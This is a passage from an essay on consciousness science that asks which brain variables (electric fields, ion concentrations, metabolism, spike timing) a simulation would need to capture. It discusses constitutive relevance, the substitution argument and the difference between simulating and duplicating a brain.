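Critics of field theories cite experiments that tried to disrupt the fields. In the early 1950s Lashley, Chow and Semmes placed strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of monkeys to short-circuit its currents, and the animals could still recognise patterns. A defender can reply that foil on the surface leaves the fields deeper in the tissue largely intact. She can also say that the experiment tested recognition and not experience, but this makes the theory harder to test. Another objection is that ordinary electrical equipment also produces complicated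 fields. McFadden can answer that these fields do not carry integrated information to motor neurons. But then his theory depends heavily on the field's causal role, and a functionalist will ask why something other than a field could not play that role.

A metric for either theory would have to record the field at many points, because the field can vary over a fraction of a millimetre. If the points are 0.1 mm apart, each cubic millimetre of brain contains 1,000 of them, and the metric would need the field's strength and direction at each one about every millisecond. That is well within what a program can represent, but it does not settle whether a program that only calculates these numbers has what a field theory requires.

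### Ions and neuromodulators

The fluid between neurons contains potassium, calcium and magnesium ions, whose concentrations affect how easily the neurons fire. In *Changes in the composition of brain interstitial ions control the sleep-wake cycle*, Ding, O'Donnell and colleagues (2016) found that changes in these concentrations can cause changes in neural activity as well as result from them. Neuroscientists had long treated the concentration changes as a by-product of activity. The table gives the team's measurements from the cortex of mice in millimoles per litre (mM), as Rasmussen and colleagues report them.

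| Ion | Concentration in sleep | Change on waking | Change from waking to isoflurane anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 3.7 | +0.40 | −0.37 |
| Calcium | 1.36 | −0.13 | +0.26 |

Magnesium, like calcium, rose by 0.1 to 0.2 mM when the mice fell asleep or received an anaesthetic. Ding and colleagues then gave the fluid over part of the cortex of sleeping mice the composition it has during waking. Electrical activity there took on the pattern typical of an awake animal.

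*Hypocretin as a Hub for Arousal and Motivation* describes this as a reversible switch between sleep and wakefulness, which goes beyond the experiment's results. Monai (2026) points out in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* that the treatment changed local activity but did not fully wake the animal. The experiment therefore shows that ions can change the activity of a patch of cortex, but not that they can make a sleeping mouse conscious.

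Potassium affects neurons partly through its equilibrium potential, the voltage at which it has no net tendency to flow across the membrane. At body temperature, a change from 3.7 to 4.1 mM outside the cell shifts this voltage by

26.7 mV × ln(4.1 ÷ 3.7) ≈ 2.7 mV.

The membrane voltage usually changes by less, because other ions also influence it. But a shift of even a millivolt or two can change how a region behaves if it occurs in the same direction in every neuron there. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a simulated neuron that fired in regular bursts at 3.9 mM of potassium, irregularly at 4.4 mM and in a steady sequence of single spikes at 4.9 mM. This range is more than twice the natural rise on waking, so potassium alone may not produce the full change from bursts to single spikes. In a simulated cortical circuit, lowering calcium from 1.4 to 1.25 mM, which is close to the change that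 occurs in mice, switched the neurons from synchronized to unsynchronized firing.

The effects of these ion concentrations vary across the nervous system. In the isolated spinal cord of newborn mice, raising potassium or lowering calcium increased burst firing, the opposite of what the cortical simulations would suggest. A simulation therefore needs both the right concentrations and the right kinds of neuron.

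Potassium concentration is a poor guide to whether an animal is conscious. Monai reports that potassium in an awake mouse's cortex rises by 0.6 to 1.0 mM when the mouse starts to walk, beginning just before it moves. This is larger than the change on waking. A metric that added up differences in potassium would therefore treat walking and staying still as more different than being awake and being asleep. To avoid this, its designer would have to weight the same difference differently depending on the state of the rest of the brain, or compare potassium's effects instead of its amount.

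There is less evidence in humans. *Ion concentrations in CSF and serum are differentially and precisely regulated* mentions that the potassium in people's cerebrospinal fluid is lower in the early morning than in the afternoon, which fits a daily rhythm but is little evidence about consciousness. According to *Chloride ions in health and disease*, chloride inside neurons in the cortex rises during waking, and lowering it in sleep-deprived animals restored their performance on cognitive tasks.

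Neuromodulators are chemicals such as noradrenaline, dopamine and acetylcholine that alter how whole populations of neurons respond. Their levels are also continuous variables, and are hard to separate from ion levels. When Ding and colleagues applied neuromodulators to slices of cortex, potassium rose by 0.43 mM even though a toxin prevented the neurons from firing. Other experiments that Monai reviews found that changing potassium altered the release of noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin. No single experiment has demonstrated the complete loop from neuromodulators to potassium and back.

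Rasmussen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2016 experiment, argue that ions are part of how the brain controls its own state. Someone could accept this causal claim and still hold that ions affect experience only by changing how neurons fire, just as a computer's temperature can affect a calculation without being part of it.

A coarse description of potassium may be enough to distinguish its sleeping concentration from its waking one. An accuracy of 0.1 mM, updated every second or so for each small region, would do this. Keeping the equilibrium potential accurate to 0.1 mV would require tracking the potassium concentration to within about 0.014 mM, roughly how much one spike raises it nearby. Calcium in the narrow gap between two neurons at a synapse may fall and recover in less than a second, too quickly and in too small a space for the usual electrodes to measure.

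### Metabolism and the flow of energy

Living cells constantly use energy to maintain themselves, and the rate at which a brain does so changes with consciousness. Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, measured how much glucose the brains of injured patients consumed. A threshold of 42% of the normal rate separated patients with signs of awareness from those without, and correctly indicated whether a patient was aware, or would soon recover awareness, in 94% of cases. But a brain that uses little glucose also has little neural activity, so this result alone gives no reason to prefer energy use to neural activity as the constitutive variable.

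The case for metabolism rests mainly on theory. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness may depend on our nature as living organisms. On his account, the brain predicts and regulates the state of the body, including its heart rate, blood sugar and hormones, and feelings are how this regulation appears from the inside. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes several related views. Fuchs holds that self-awareness is based on the self-regulation of the whole organism, not on a model of the organism that the brain computes. Bennett and colleagues argue that nothing feels good or bad to a system that cannot cease to exist. Bishop and Nasuto make the strongest claim, identifying consciousness with metabolic organisation itself.

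These views require very different variables. The regulation Seth describes involves quantities that mostly change over seconds or minutes, and a metric could track them with a few hundred numbers for the whole body. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also discusses the biologist Nick Lane, who traces the roots of feeling to the electrical gradients across membranes inside single cells. A difference of 150 mV across a membrane 5 nanometres thick produces a field of 30 million mV per millimetre, millions of times stronger than the fields between neurons. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, the field weakens and thousands of proteins change shape together. A metric that included these changes would have to describe individual membranes, and perhaps individual proteins.

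In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. A machine could regulate its own temperature and energy supply, for example. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* says that it is often unclear which of Seth's considerations his argument depends on. This is a practical problem for anyone building a metric, because a list of differences between brains and computers does not show which ones to include.

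Schilling and Krauss (2026) state in *Can artificial systems become conscious?* that no biological process has so far turned out to be uniquely necessary for consciousness. They add that experts' definitions of life form a continuous spectrum, so saying that consciousness requires life leaves open which features of life matter. They also note that people with neural implants show no sign of disrupted experience. This is weak evidence, since the implants mostly replace sense organs and connections to muscles and leave the cortex alone. Someone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism can also reply that the lack of evidence for a uniquely necessary process is to be expected, because every system we know to be conscious is alive.

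### Continuity in time itself

A program can sample all the variables discussed so far at intervals. *System, Subsystem, Hive* describes a different proposal, from Fekete and Edelman, that experience takes time to unfold and that its apparent continuity requires a process that is continuous in time. Integrated information theory instead treats experience as a series of discrete moments, each belonging to a system in a particular state.

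*Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* argues that the conscious mind is discrete rather than continuous, partly because we can distinguish only a limited number of patches in the visual field and a limited number of moments. Its author finds this discreteness self-evident but reports that others have the opposite intuition. Introspection is unlikely to decide the matter. A limit on what someone can distinguish does not make the thing itself discrete, since a blurred photograph can still vary smoothly. Apparent continuity is also weak evidence of a continuous process, since a film looks continuous although it consists of separate frames.

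In *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems*, Monaco and Hwang (2022) cite evidence from mice and humans for brain states that are discrete in space and time. Some of these states are related to movement and last about a third of a second. This evidence concerns cognition rather than consciousness, and a continuous process could still produce such states, as a ball rolling over hilly ground settles in one valley after another.

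If experience needs strict continuity, a shorter time step does not help, because a program with microsecond steps is just as discontinuous as one with millisecond steps. The metric would need a separate term for whether the process is continuous, and defenders of the proposal would have to specify which process they mean. As Turing pointed out, the physical parts of a digital computer move continuously, even though the program is defined in terms of jumps between discrete states. Defenders could answer that the variables that carry the experience must be continuous, not just the hardware, but they would then have to specify those variables.

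### Biological computationalism

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru hold that brains compute in a way that combines many of the variables above, and that consciousness may require this style of computation. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, they view the physical and energetic properties of living tissue as constitutive of the computations that can support consciousness.

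Milinkovic and Aru's argument relies on two features of the brain. The first is that its computation is hybrid. As Milinkovic explains in Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), neurons produce discrete events such as spikes within changing voltages, chemical gradients and flows of ions. These continuous processes influence when the events occur, and the events alter the continuous processes in turn. The second feature is scale-inseparability, by which they mean that a change at any scale, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, alters the computation at the others. They attribute this coupling to the need to save energy. Engineers, by contrast, design a computer so that a program runs the same way regardless of what individual electrons do in its transistors.

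If they are right, a metric can't just add up separate scores for spikes, fields and ions, because two simulations could make equally large errors in each and still differ in how the variables influence one another. The researcher would have to change a variable at one scale and compare the effects at all the others. In the ion experiments, for example, a small change in potassium altered the pattern of activity in a whole patch of cortex.

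They also show that coupling alone does not prevent digital simulation. The neuron whose firing pattern changed as the potassium rose was itself a computer simulation. A program can calculate ions, voltages and spikes together and let each affect the others. Milinkovic and Aru therefore need the stronger claim that in the brain the physical process is the algorithm, so such a program only describes the computation. They accept that something other than living tissue could be conscious if it worked in the same hybrid way.

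*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) answers the point about continuous values with a version of the noise argument. On scale, it argues that computers have separate layers because these help engineers understand and maintain the machines. Evolution has no such need, so the brain's lack of layers may reflect how it evolved rather than what consciousness requires.

Monaco and Hwang dispute inseparability more directly. They propose that the brain has a base layer of computation, a level below which detail doesn't affect how one computational state leads to the next. In a computer chip, the transistors form this layer. Monaco and Hwang suggest that in the brain it consists of cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that pass activity back and forth. If so, a metric would need no variables below that level.

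Potassium is a problem for a base layer without ions, because small changes in its concentration affect the activity of whole groups of neurons. But adding one slowly changing variable for each region might be enough to fix the model, and that would be much less than modelling every scale in full. Choosing between a base layer with such additions and a model of every scale depends largely on how often the additions are needed, which nobody has yet counted for a large part of the brain.

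### What workspace and recurrent theories need

Two leading theories of consciousness apparently require only much coarser variables. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for access to a central hub, which broadcasts it to specialized systems such as those for memory, language and movement. Recurrent processing theory holds that a first sweep of signals from lower to higher visual areas is unconscious, and that experience arises when the higher areas send signals back. *From cacophony to hierarchy* classifies both as forms of computational functionalism.

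On the usual reading of workspace theory, a metric has to include which information is active, how strongly, whether it reaches the hub and which systems receive it. As a matching intervention, Kanai and Ma suggest disrupting the workspace and observing how access by the specialized systems changes. For recurrent processing theory, the metric has to include the strength and timing of the signals in each direction. For both theories, average activity in groups of neurons over periods of about 10 ms would probably be detailed enough. The voltage of one neuron or the field at one point matters only if it changes these averages.

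Coarse variables can still be continuous. In one version of workspace theory, described by Gidon and colleagues, information becomes conscious when its activation reaches a threshold and sets off synchronized activity across the brain. The activation can take any value on the way to the threshold, so a metric has to track it precisely enough to tell whether it has got there. *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates* holds both that only large-scale brain activity can account for conscious states and that consciousness depends on the brain's continuous dynamics.

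A common objection to recurrent processing theory is that feedback loops occur throughout the brain, including in circuits that seem to have nothing to do with consciousness. The theory therefore needs a way to distinguish the feedback that matters for consciousness. This could be another coarse variable, such as how long the activity lasts or how far it spreads, or a finer one, such as one based on Aru, Suzuki and Larkum's proposal about dendrites.

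Dendrites also show how a brain can need a variable that a simulation can do without. If feedback in the cortex arrives mainly through the upper dendrites of pyramidal neurons, a brain whose dendrites stop working loses the recurrent processing that the theory requires. On a computational reading, a program may carry the feedback in some other way, as long as the signals have the right effects at the right times. Someone who holds that the coupling inside the neuron is part of experience will reject that substitution, even if the simulation's large-scale activity is identical to the brain's.

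## How could anyone show that a variable is constitutive?

No experiment known today could show on its own that the voltage in a dendrite, an electric field or an ion concentration is part of what experience consists in. An experimenter can show that changing such a variable changes what people report, but the result would be the same if the variable only helped cause the experience or only helped people report it. The case for a constitutive variable therefore also depends on which theory best explains the experiments, and on the level of detail at which that theory describes the brain.

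### What a correlate can be

Researchers usually look for the neural basis of an experience by comparing moments when people have it with similar moments when they don't. In binocular rivalry, for example, researchers show a different picture to each of a person's eyes. She becomes aware of one picture and then of the other, although the pictures don't change. Brain activity that switches along with her reports is a neural correlate of what she sees.

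*The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (2012) distinguishes three roles for neural activity that correlates with an experience: it may be a substrate of the experience, a prerequisite for it or a consequence of it. Aru and colleagues independently proposed a similar division. A substrate is the nearest of the three to a constitutive variable, although de Graaf and Sack, in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (2014), also apply the word to brain events that directly cause an experience. By their definition of a prerequisite, the experience would be the same without it if the substrate could somehow arise on its own, for instance in a dream.

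Consequences can be just as hard to recognise. If pictures of beaches always remind someone of a lost friend, the brain activity behind that memory will occur every time she sees one, without being part of seeing it. Comparing many kinds of experience helps identify activity that accompanies all of them, such as whatever keeps a person awake, but it doesn't help with early visual processing that occurs only when she sees a beach.

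Timing can rule out some candidates. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* points out that brain activity before a stimulus appears can't be a substrate of seeing it, since the signal has not yet reached the brain. So in the experiment where the phase of an oscillation just before a faint flash partly predicted whether people saw the flash, phase at that moment could be at most a prerequisite. The argument leaves open whether phase is a substrate a few hundred milliseconds later, when the experience is under way.

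### Why switching something off is not enough

Suppose a researcher suppresses some brain activity and an experience disappears. *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* (Miller, 2014) explains that the suppressed activity may have been constitutive of the experience, or it may only have supported the activity that was. If the experience remains, the suppressed activity may have been irrelevant, or it may have been constitutive but redundant, because other constitutive activity was enough without it.

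For example, suppose that an experience lasts as long as activity A continues with either B or C. A researcher suppresses B, and the experience remains. Suppressing either A or C then ends it, so she concludes that A and C are the smallest set sufficient for the experience. But A may only support the experience without being part of it, and B may have been part of it until she suppressed B. If she had suppressed C first, she would have concluded that the set was A and B.

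Miller compares this procedure to Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower until it falls. Players learn which of the remaining blocks the tower can't stand without, but some of these may only support the tower, and some of the blocks removed earlier may have been constitutive. He thinks combining suppression with stimulation could identify some constitutive activity, but not all of it.

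Continuous variables add a difficulty because an experimenter can only change the value of a potassium concentration or a membrane voltage, not switch it off. Removing all the potassium from around a neuron would disrupt everything else the neuron does. If raising the concentration from 3.7 to 4.1 mM makes no difference to experience, the experimenter has learned only about that range.

### Mutual manipulability

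Biologists face a more general version of this problem when they ask which parts of an organism belong to a mechanism. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to what the whole does if changing either one changes the other. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich give the example of a small worm that backs away when someone touches its head. Silencing a certain touch neuron stops the worm from backing away, and touching the worm's head makes the neuron fire.

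The difficulty with Craver's test is in changing the whole. Craver relied on James Woodward's account of interventions, in which an experimenter tests whether one thing affects another by changing the first without changing the second by any other route. But nobody can change a choir's chord without changing what at least one singer sings. The singer's new note is part of the new chord, so it isn't a separate effect of the chord. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, conclude that under Woodward's account, Craver's test implies either that no part is ever constitutively relevant or that constitution is a kind of causation.

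Craver and his co-authors responded by describing the experiments differently. In the new version, the experimenter changes the input to a process, such as the touch, and measures its output, such as the worm's retreat. A part's activity belongs to the process if the experiments meet four conditions:

1. Preventing the activity while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating the activity produces the output.
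3. When the input leads to the output, the activity occurs too.
4. The activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range of strength, in all of these experiments.

The fourth condition is especially important for continuous variables. Touching the worm makes its neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but no touch would. Similarly, applying a field of 50 mV per millimetre to a brain reveals little about natural fields of up to 2 mV per millimetre.

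However, the new test includes too much when it is applied to consciousness. Suppose the input is red light and the output is the spoken word "red". Blocking the nerves that control the tongue prevents the output, and stimulating them in the right pattern, along with the nerves of the other speech muscles, would produce it. All these nerves are also active whenever red light leads someone to say "red". They could therefore pass the test, although hardly anyone thinks they are part of seeing red. The test finds the parts of the whole process from the light to the word, so a researcher looking for the parts of the experience would have to know where in this process the experience begins and ends.

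Failing the test also doesn't show that a part is not a constituent. Craver and colleagues accept this and give two examples. Removing one kidney may not noticeably change the blood, because the other kidney compensates. Nobody can make a bicycle move by stimulating the bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the pedal axle, but Craver and colleagues still count it as part of the mechanism. A brain's energy supply is like the bracket, because nothing else works without it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that if such standing conditions count as constituents, it is hard to say why gravity doesn't.

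Baumgartner and Casini also describe a system that passes the test even though one of its parts can never carry a signal from the input to the output. This part responds to the input only under one background condition and influences the output only under others, but each experiment succeeds if the experimenter performs it under a suitable condition. In a brain, ion concentrations and neuromodulators could be such background conditions. An experimenter who stimulates neurons in drowsy animals and records from them in alert ones might therefore wrongly conclude that the neurons carry signals from input to output.

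### Constitution as a link that nobody can break

Baumgartner and Casini instead define constitution by the impossibility of changing a whole without changing its parts. On their No De-Coupling theory, a set of parts constitutes a phenomenon if everything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, no member is superfluous, and the link still holds whatever further causes are discovered.

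The earlier example of hot water shows how such a link can support a claim of constitution. A flame, a microwave oven and an electric heater all raise the water's temperature and make its molecules move faster. Nobody has found a way to do one without the other. The best explanation is that the water's heat consists in the motion of its molecules. A theory that treats heat and motion as merely two effects of the same causes could also describe these results, but it would not explain why the two always change together.

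Under this definition, a field should be added to a list of variables that already includes the spikes only if changing the field can change experience while every spike and every other variable on the list stays the same. Otherwise, the spikes and the other variables already account for every change in experience.

### Holding every spike fixed

Suppose that a volunteer looks at a red patch while an experimenter doubles the electric field in part of her visual cortex from 1 to 2 mV per millimetre. Ordinarily, some neurons close to their firing threshold would now fire a little earlier or later. But the experimenter also has an imaginary device that injects just enough current into each neuron to make it fire exactly when it would have fired without the change. (The injected currents would produce fields of their own, so she has to allow for these too.)

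The volunteer's lips, tongue and fingers move only when spikes reach their muscles. Since every spike is the same as it would have been otherwise, she says "red" at the same moment and in the same tone. She would say this even if the patch now looked green to her, or if she had stopped seeing anything.

If the experimenter turns off the device, the field can alter the spikes, and the volunteer may say that the patch looks dimmer. But this doesn't show that the field is part of her experience, because the altered spikes might have had the same effect without the field. Turning down the lamp would also make the patch look dimmer, and the lamp is not part of her experience.

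| | If the field is part of experience | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The field changes and every spike stays the same | Same report | Same report |
| The field changes and alters some spikes | Report may change | Report may change |

The reports cannot distinguish the two possibilities in either row. Altering the spikes while holding the field fixed instead doesn't help, because this could change the report whether or not the field also matters.

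Even theories on which consciousness is a field could differ about this case, and the volunteer says "red" whichever theory is right. On Pockett's theory, changing the field's pattern should change the experience. On McFadden's, the experience might cease, because the device cancels the field's influence on motor neurons.

A delayed report would not show whether the stronger field had changed the volunteer's experience. The field could alter some synapses while the device was on, and once it was off, those synapses could lead her to say that the patch had looked strange, whether or not she had a strange experience at the time.

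The unchanged report is no evidence against field theories, because a similar test would give the same result for the visual cortex. An experimenter with a similar device could hold only the motor neurons' spikes fixed and change the spikes in the visual cortex. The volunteer would again say "red", whatever she saw, but almost everyone would still think that activity in the visual cortex affects what people see.

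### The substitution argument

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020), by Kleiner and Hoel, uses this kind of case in an argument about testing theories of consciousness. To test a theory, a researcher infers a person's experience from the person's report, and uses the theory to predict the experience from what is happening in the person's brain. If the inference and the prediction disagree, the researcher counts this against the theory.

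Suppose she replaces the system with one that gives the same reports but works differently inside. Her inference stays the same because the reports do. If the theory depends on the internal differences, its prediction changes, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two systems. Kleiner and Hoel present this as a correction and generalization of the unfolding argument, which challenges integrated information theory by replacing a system with feedback loops with one that has none.

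The fixed-spikes test is a substitution of this kind. Suppose a field theory predicts that the volunteer sees red at 1 mV per millimetre and green at 2. She says "red" both times, so if the researcher believes both reports, the field theory has failed. A theory on which only spikes matter predicts red both times and passes. But it would have passed whatever she experienced, so it passed because the researcher decided to believe the reports.

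A theory can avoid the argument by making its predictions depend only on the reports. But then its predictions can never disagree with the reports, so nothing could count against the theory. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) calls such theories trivial and extends the argument to functionalist theories. Any theory that distinguishes between two programs with the same outputs faces the same objection as the field theory.

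Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. The clearest case is a theory on which experience depends only on what a system does with its inputs, since it makes the same prediction for any two systems that do the same thing. However, this reply doesn't protect Kanai and Ma's theory, which distinguishes a mechanism from a lookup table with the same outputs. Their definition also distinguishes a machine from its unfolded copy, but the substitution argument raises the question of how anyone could test whether such differences matter to experience.

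Kleiner and Hoel blame the way consciousness researchers use reports, not any particular theory. One sensible response is to stop trusting reports in some of these cases. In the fixed-spikes test, the device determines what the volunteer says, so her report is no longer evidence about what she sees, just as a fuel gauge is no longer evidence about the tank once someone glues its needle in place. On this response, the test doesn't refute the field theory, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it either.

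### Can a successful theory settle the question?

Scientists often accept claims about things they can't observe because the claims follow from a theory that has succeeded elsewhere. Nobody has directly measured the temperature at the centre of the Sun, but physicists are confident about it because their theories also explain the Sun's size, mass and brightness. Similarly, researchers could come to trust a theory of consciousness by testing it on healthy adults whose reports there is no special reason to doubt, then apply it to the volunteer whose spikes were held fixed.

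This works only if rival theories make different predictions in the ordinary cases. In a normal brain, fields vary with the activity that produces them, so a theory about fields and a theory about spikes may predict the same reports. If measurements of the field were better than any measurements of spikes at predicting which colours people confuse, that would be evidence for the field theory. It would not be conclusive, because the field in one place reflects the activity of many neurons, including some whose spikes the researchers had not recorded.

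Inference to the best explanation runs into a similar problem. Someone who thinks that spikes are enough can say that adding the field complicates her theory without explaining any more reports. McFadden can answer that a field better explains the unity of experience. They disagree about what needs explaining as well as how to explain it. People could measure the temperature of hot water in many ways before anyone could explain it by the motion of molecules, but we have no equally independent measure of experience.

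A researcher could also infer an identity directly. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* argues that the right neural correlate of a conscious state, whichever it turns out to be, is identical with that state rather than a cause of it. If this is correct, nobody has to explain how brain activity produces an experience distinct from it. But the argument doesn't identify the right correlate, so a researcher still has to decide whether the correlate includes the field.

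### Could experience change without any report of it?

The most direct reply to the fixed-spikes test is that it makes no sense to suppose the patch turned green for the volunteer while everything she said, did and later remembered stayed the same. On this view, something that makes no difference to what a person says, does or remembers is not an experience. Arguments about gradually replacing someone's neurons often rely on a related idea, that a person could hardly fail to notice a large change in her own experience.

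Kleiner and Hoel mention global workspace theory and Daniel Dennett's comparison of consciousness to "fame in the brain" as views on which reports and experiences may not be independent. If being conscious of red partly consists in having the information available for speech, memory and action, then the volunteer's experience can't change unless what is available to her changes. Every spike stays the same, so if availability depends only on spikes, neither it nor her experience has changed.

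The difficulty is saying how close the connection is. People who are completely paralysed can't report anything but may still have experiences, so a defender of this view would probably appeal to what they would report if they could. But on this more plausible version, the volunteer's case is no longer simple. If the experimenter turned off the device, a field that affects spikes could change what the volunteer said. Only a field that never affects anything else, like Pockett's, would be clearly irrelevant.

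Someone who accepts this view can leave such a field out of an approximation metric, but not every internal variable, because what a person would report under other conditions depends on how their brain works inside. Someone who rejects the view has to allow for differences that no report could reveal, and choose a metric partly on theoretical grounds.

### Which grain belongs to the system?

Even a successful test would apply to a variable at a particular grain. Kanai and Ma's conditions for an intrinsic partition don't determine which grain to use, because several partitions of the same system can meet them. Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem.

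A ring of twelve numbered lamps illustrates the problem. One lamp is lit, and each electrical pulse moves the light to the next lamp. The only intervention is to send an extra pulse. If we divide the lamps into a first half and a second half, the half that contains the light doesn't determine which half will contain it after the next pulse, because the light sometimes stays in the same half and sometimes leaves it. This partition therefore isn't closed. If we divide the lamps into odd and even, every pulse moves the light between the two groups, so this partition is closed. The partition that treats each lamp separately is also closed.

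A ring of six lamps has the same organisation as this ring at the odd-even grain, but not at the grain of single lamps, because twelve states can't pair one-to-one with six. Both descriptions reflect what the pulses do, however anyone interprets the lamps. Whether the small ring realizes the organisation of the large one therefore depends on which grain matters.

According to integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, a system is conscious only at the grain where its integrated information is highest. Integrated information roughly measures how far the causal powers of a whole go beyond those of its parts. If it were 2 for a brain's ion channels, 4 for its neurons and 7 for groups of neurons, the brain would be conscious only at the grain of groups. A single neuron's voltage would then matter only through its effect on the state of a group.

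Kanai and Ma don't adopt this rule. They allow that a system might be conscious at several grains at once, so a simulation that matched a brain at a coarse grain could share the experience at that grain, even if it differed at a finer one. They also question how integrated information theory chooses its units, which could be combinations of parts, such as the sum of two voltages, rather than physical parts such as transistors. They suggest that a future version of their own theory could use integrated information, or a related measure, to select a grain.

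The exclusion postulate gives a definite answer in principle, which is an advantage over Kanai and Ma, who leave the question open. But nobody can calculate integrated information for a whole brain at every grain. The postulate also needs independent support, and a test that relied on reports would be open to the substitution argument.

Kanai and Ma say that their theorems are unaffected, because the theorems apply once somebody has fixed the grain. That is correct, but a researcher can't use them to judge a simulation until she has fixed the grain and has a reason to think it is the one experience depends on.

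### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Real neural circuits can also match at one grain and differ at another, which biologists call degeneracy. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit based on one that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. In the animals, the neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the properties of their neurons, such as how many ion channels of each type they had. Many very different versions produced almost the same rhythm.

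Suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of a synapse multiplied by the neuron's sensitivity. One animal has a strength of 2 and a sensitivity of 6, and another has a strength of 4 and a sensitivity of 3, so the response is 12 in both. A simulation built from the averages, 3 and 4.5, has a response of 13.5. Its parameters are closer to each animal's than the two animals' parameters are to each other, but its response matches neither animal's.

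A simulation can therefore match a circuit's function with different parameters, as long as they compensate for each other. Matching the parameters themselves may require great accuracy, because small errors in several of them can combine to change the rhythm.

If a drug reduces each neuron's sensitivity by 1, the first animal's response falls to 10 and the second's to 8. By Kanai and Ma's definition, the animals have different causal organisations if this intervention counts, but may have the same one if it doesn't. If human brains are degenerate in this way, two people with similar experiences could be far apart by a strict metric. A person's experience might also survive a change in one parameter because another had compensated for it, so an experiment that found no apparent change in experience would not show that the first parameter was irrelevant.

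## Is a number that tracks a variable enough?

Suppose neuroscientists agreed that the brain's electric field is constitutive of consciousness, and on the grain at which it matters. A programmer could then add a number for the field's strength at every relevant point and keep these numbers accurate to within the noise. The simulation would then match the brain's field on a metric that compares values, but not on one that compares physical quantities, because the computer would have numbers for the field but no such field. Several philosophers and neuroscientists argue that a conscious machine would need more than the right numbers. They disagree about what else, so a machine could satisfy some of them and not others.

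### One simulation, two verdicts

Suppose the electric field at one point in a brain rises from 1.5 to 1.6 mV per millimetre. The program stores the field's strength in tenths, using five bits. Each bit is a capacitor in a memory chip, charged for 1 and discharged for 0.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Field in the brain (mV per mm) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Number in the program (tenths of a mV per mm) | 15 | 16 |
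| Bits in memory | 01111 | 10000 |
| Charged capacitors | 4 | 1 |

A metric that compares values gives a distance of zero both before and after the change. A metric that compares quantities requires measuring a field in the computer. If a probe at the corresponding place detects no field, the distance is 1.5 mV per millimetre before the change and 1.6 after it. The computer does contain electric fields, for instance inside its charged capacitors, but they don't change in step with the brain's field. Here the number of charged capacitors falls from four to one while the brain's field gets stronger. Adding more bits would not reduce the distance between the quantities.

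Kanai and Ma's rule that the metric must include the relevant continuous variables is compatible with both readings. Their definition of realization favours the reading that requires only the variables' values, because they pair each readout of the brain with a readout of the machine and don't require the two to measure the same quantity. But to play the field's role, the number must influence the simulated voltages as the field influences the real ones.

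### Duplicating a fire and a brain

Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, explains what it would take to reproduce the quantities themselves. On his account, a scientific model consists of mathematical rules, an interpretation that assigns a measurable property to each variable, and another that specifies the physical processes behind the changes. A simulation only has to match the mathematics, but a duplicate must also have those properties and change through those processes.

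Brinz's example is a model of a forest fire on a grid. Each square is empty or holds either an unburned or a burning tree. At every step, unburned trees next to a burning one catch fire, and burning trees leave empty squares. A laptop that runs this model simulates a fire, but its capacitors don't burn. Students could instead put candles on a chessboard and light and remove them according to the rules. The candles really burn, but the students spread the fire, so this is still a simulation. If the students use matches placed so close together that each one ignites its neighbours, the heat itself spreads the fire, and the board duplicates the forest fire relative to the model.

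Brinz then applies the definition to a 2008 brain model by Izhikevich and Edelman, which has a million neurons and half a billion synapses. A duplicate relative to this model would need parts with the voltages, capacitances and currents of neurons. It would have to produce spikes, and its dynamics would have to depend on the transport of ions. Its synapses would have to respond to dopamine and enzymes and change over short and long periods. The parts would also need the right connections. As with simulations, the match doesn't have to be perfect, because Brinz allows each measured property a margin of error.

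The model's equations contain no electric field between the cells, so a duplicate relative to this model could lack one. Brinz accepts that duplication always depends on the choice of model. For example, a metal and ceramic heart duplicates the heart as a pump, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its anatomy but can't pump blood. His definition makes the demand for physical quantities precise, but it gives no reason to think consciousness requires any particular one. He also thinks many cognitive abilities may require duplicating only the brain's computations.

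### A quantity that rises with the field

Brinz relaxes the definition for computations because the same computation can run in different media. A magnetic AND gate duplicates an electronic one even though it uses magnetization instead of voltage. To duplicate a neural network's computation, a machine needs, for each variable, a measurable quantity that rises and falls in proportion to it. A network of wooden levers, strings and pulleys meets this condition because the displacement of a lever represents the activity of a neuron, but a digital computer doesn't, because its capacitors don't gain charge in proportion to the numbers they store.

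The philosopher Corey Maley similarly defines analog representation as one in which the physical magnitude itself varies with what it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. The magnitude doesn't have to be continuous. A clock hand that jumps once a second is still analog on this definition, because its angle increases with the time. So the problem with the five bits is that nothing in the chip increases when the field does, not that they change in steps.

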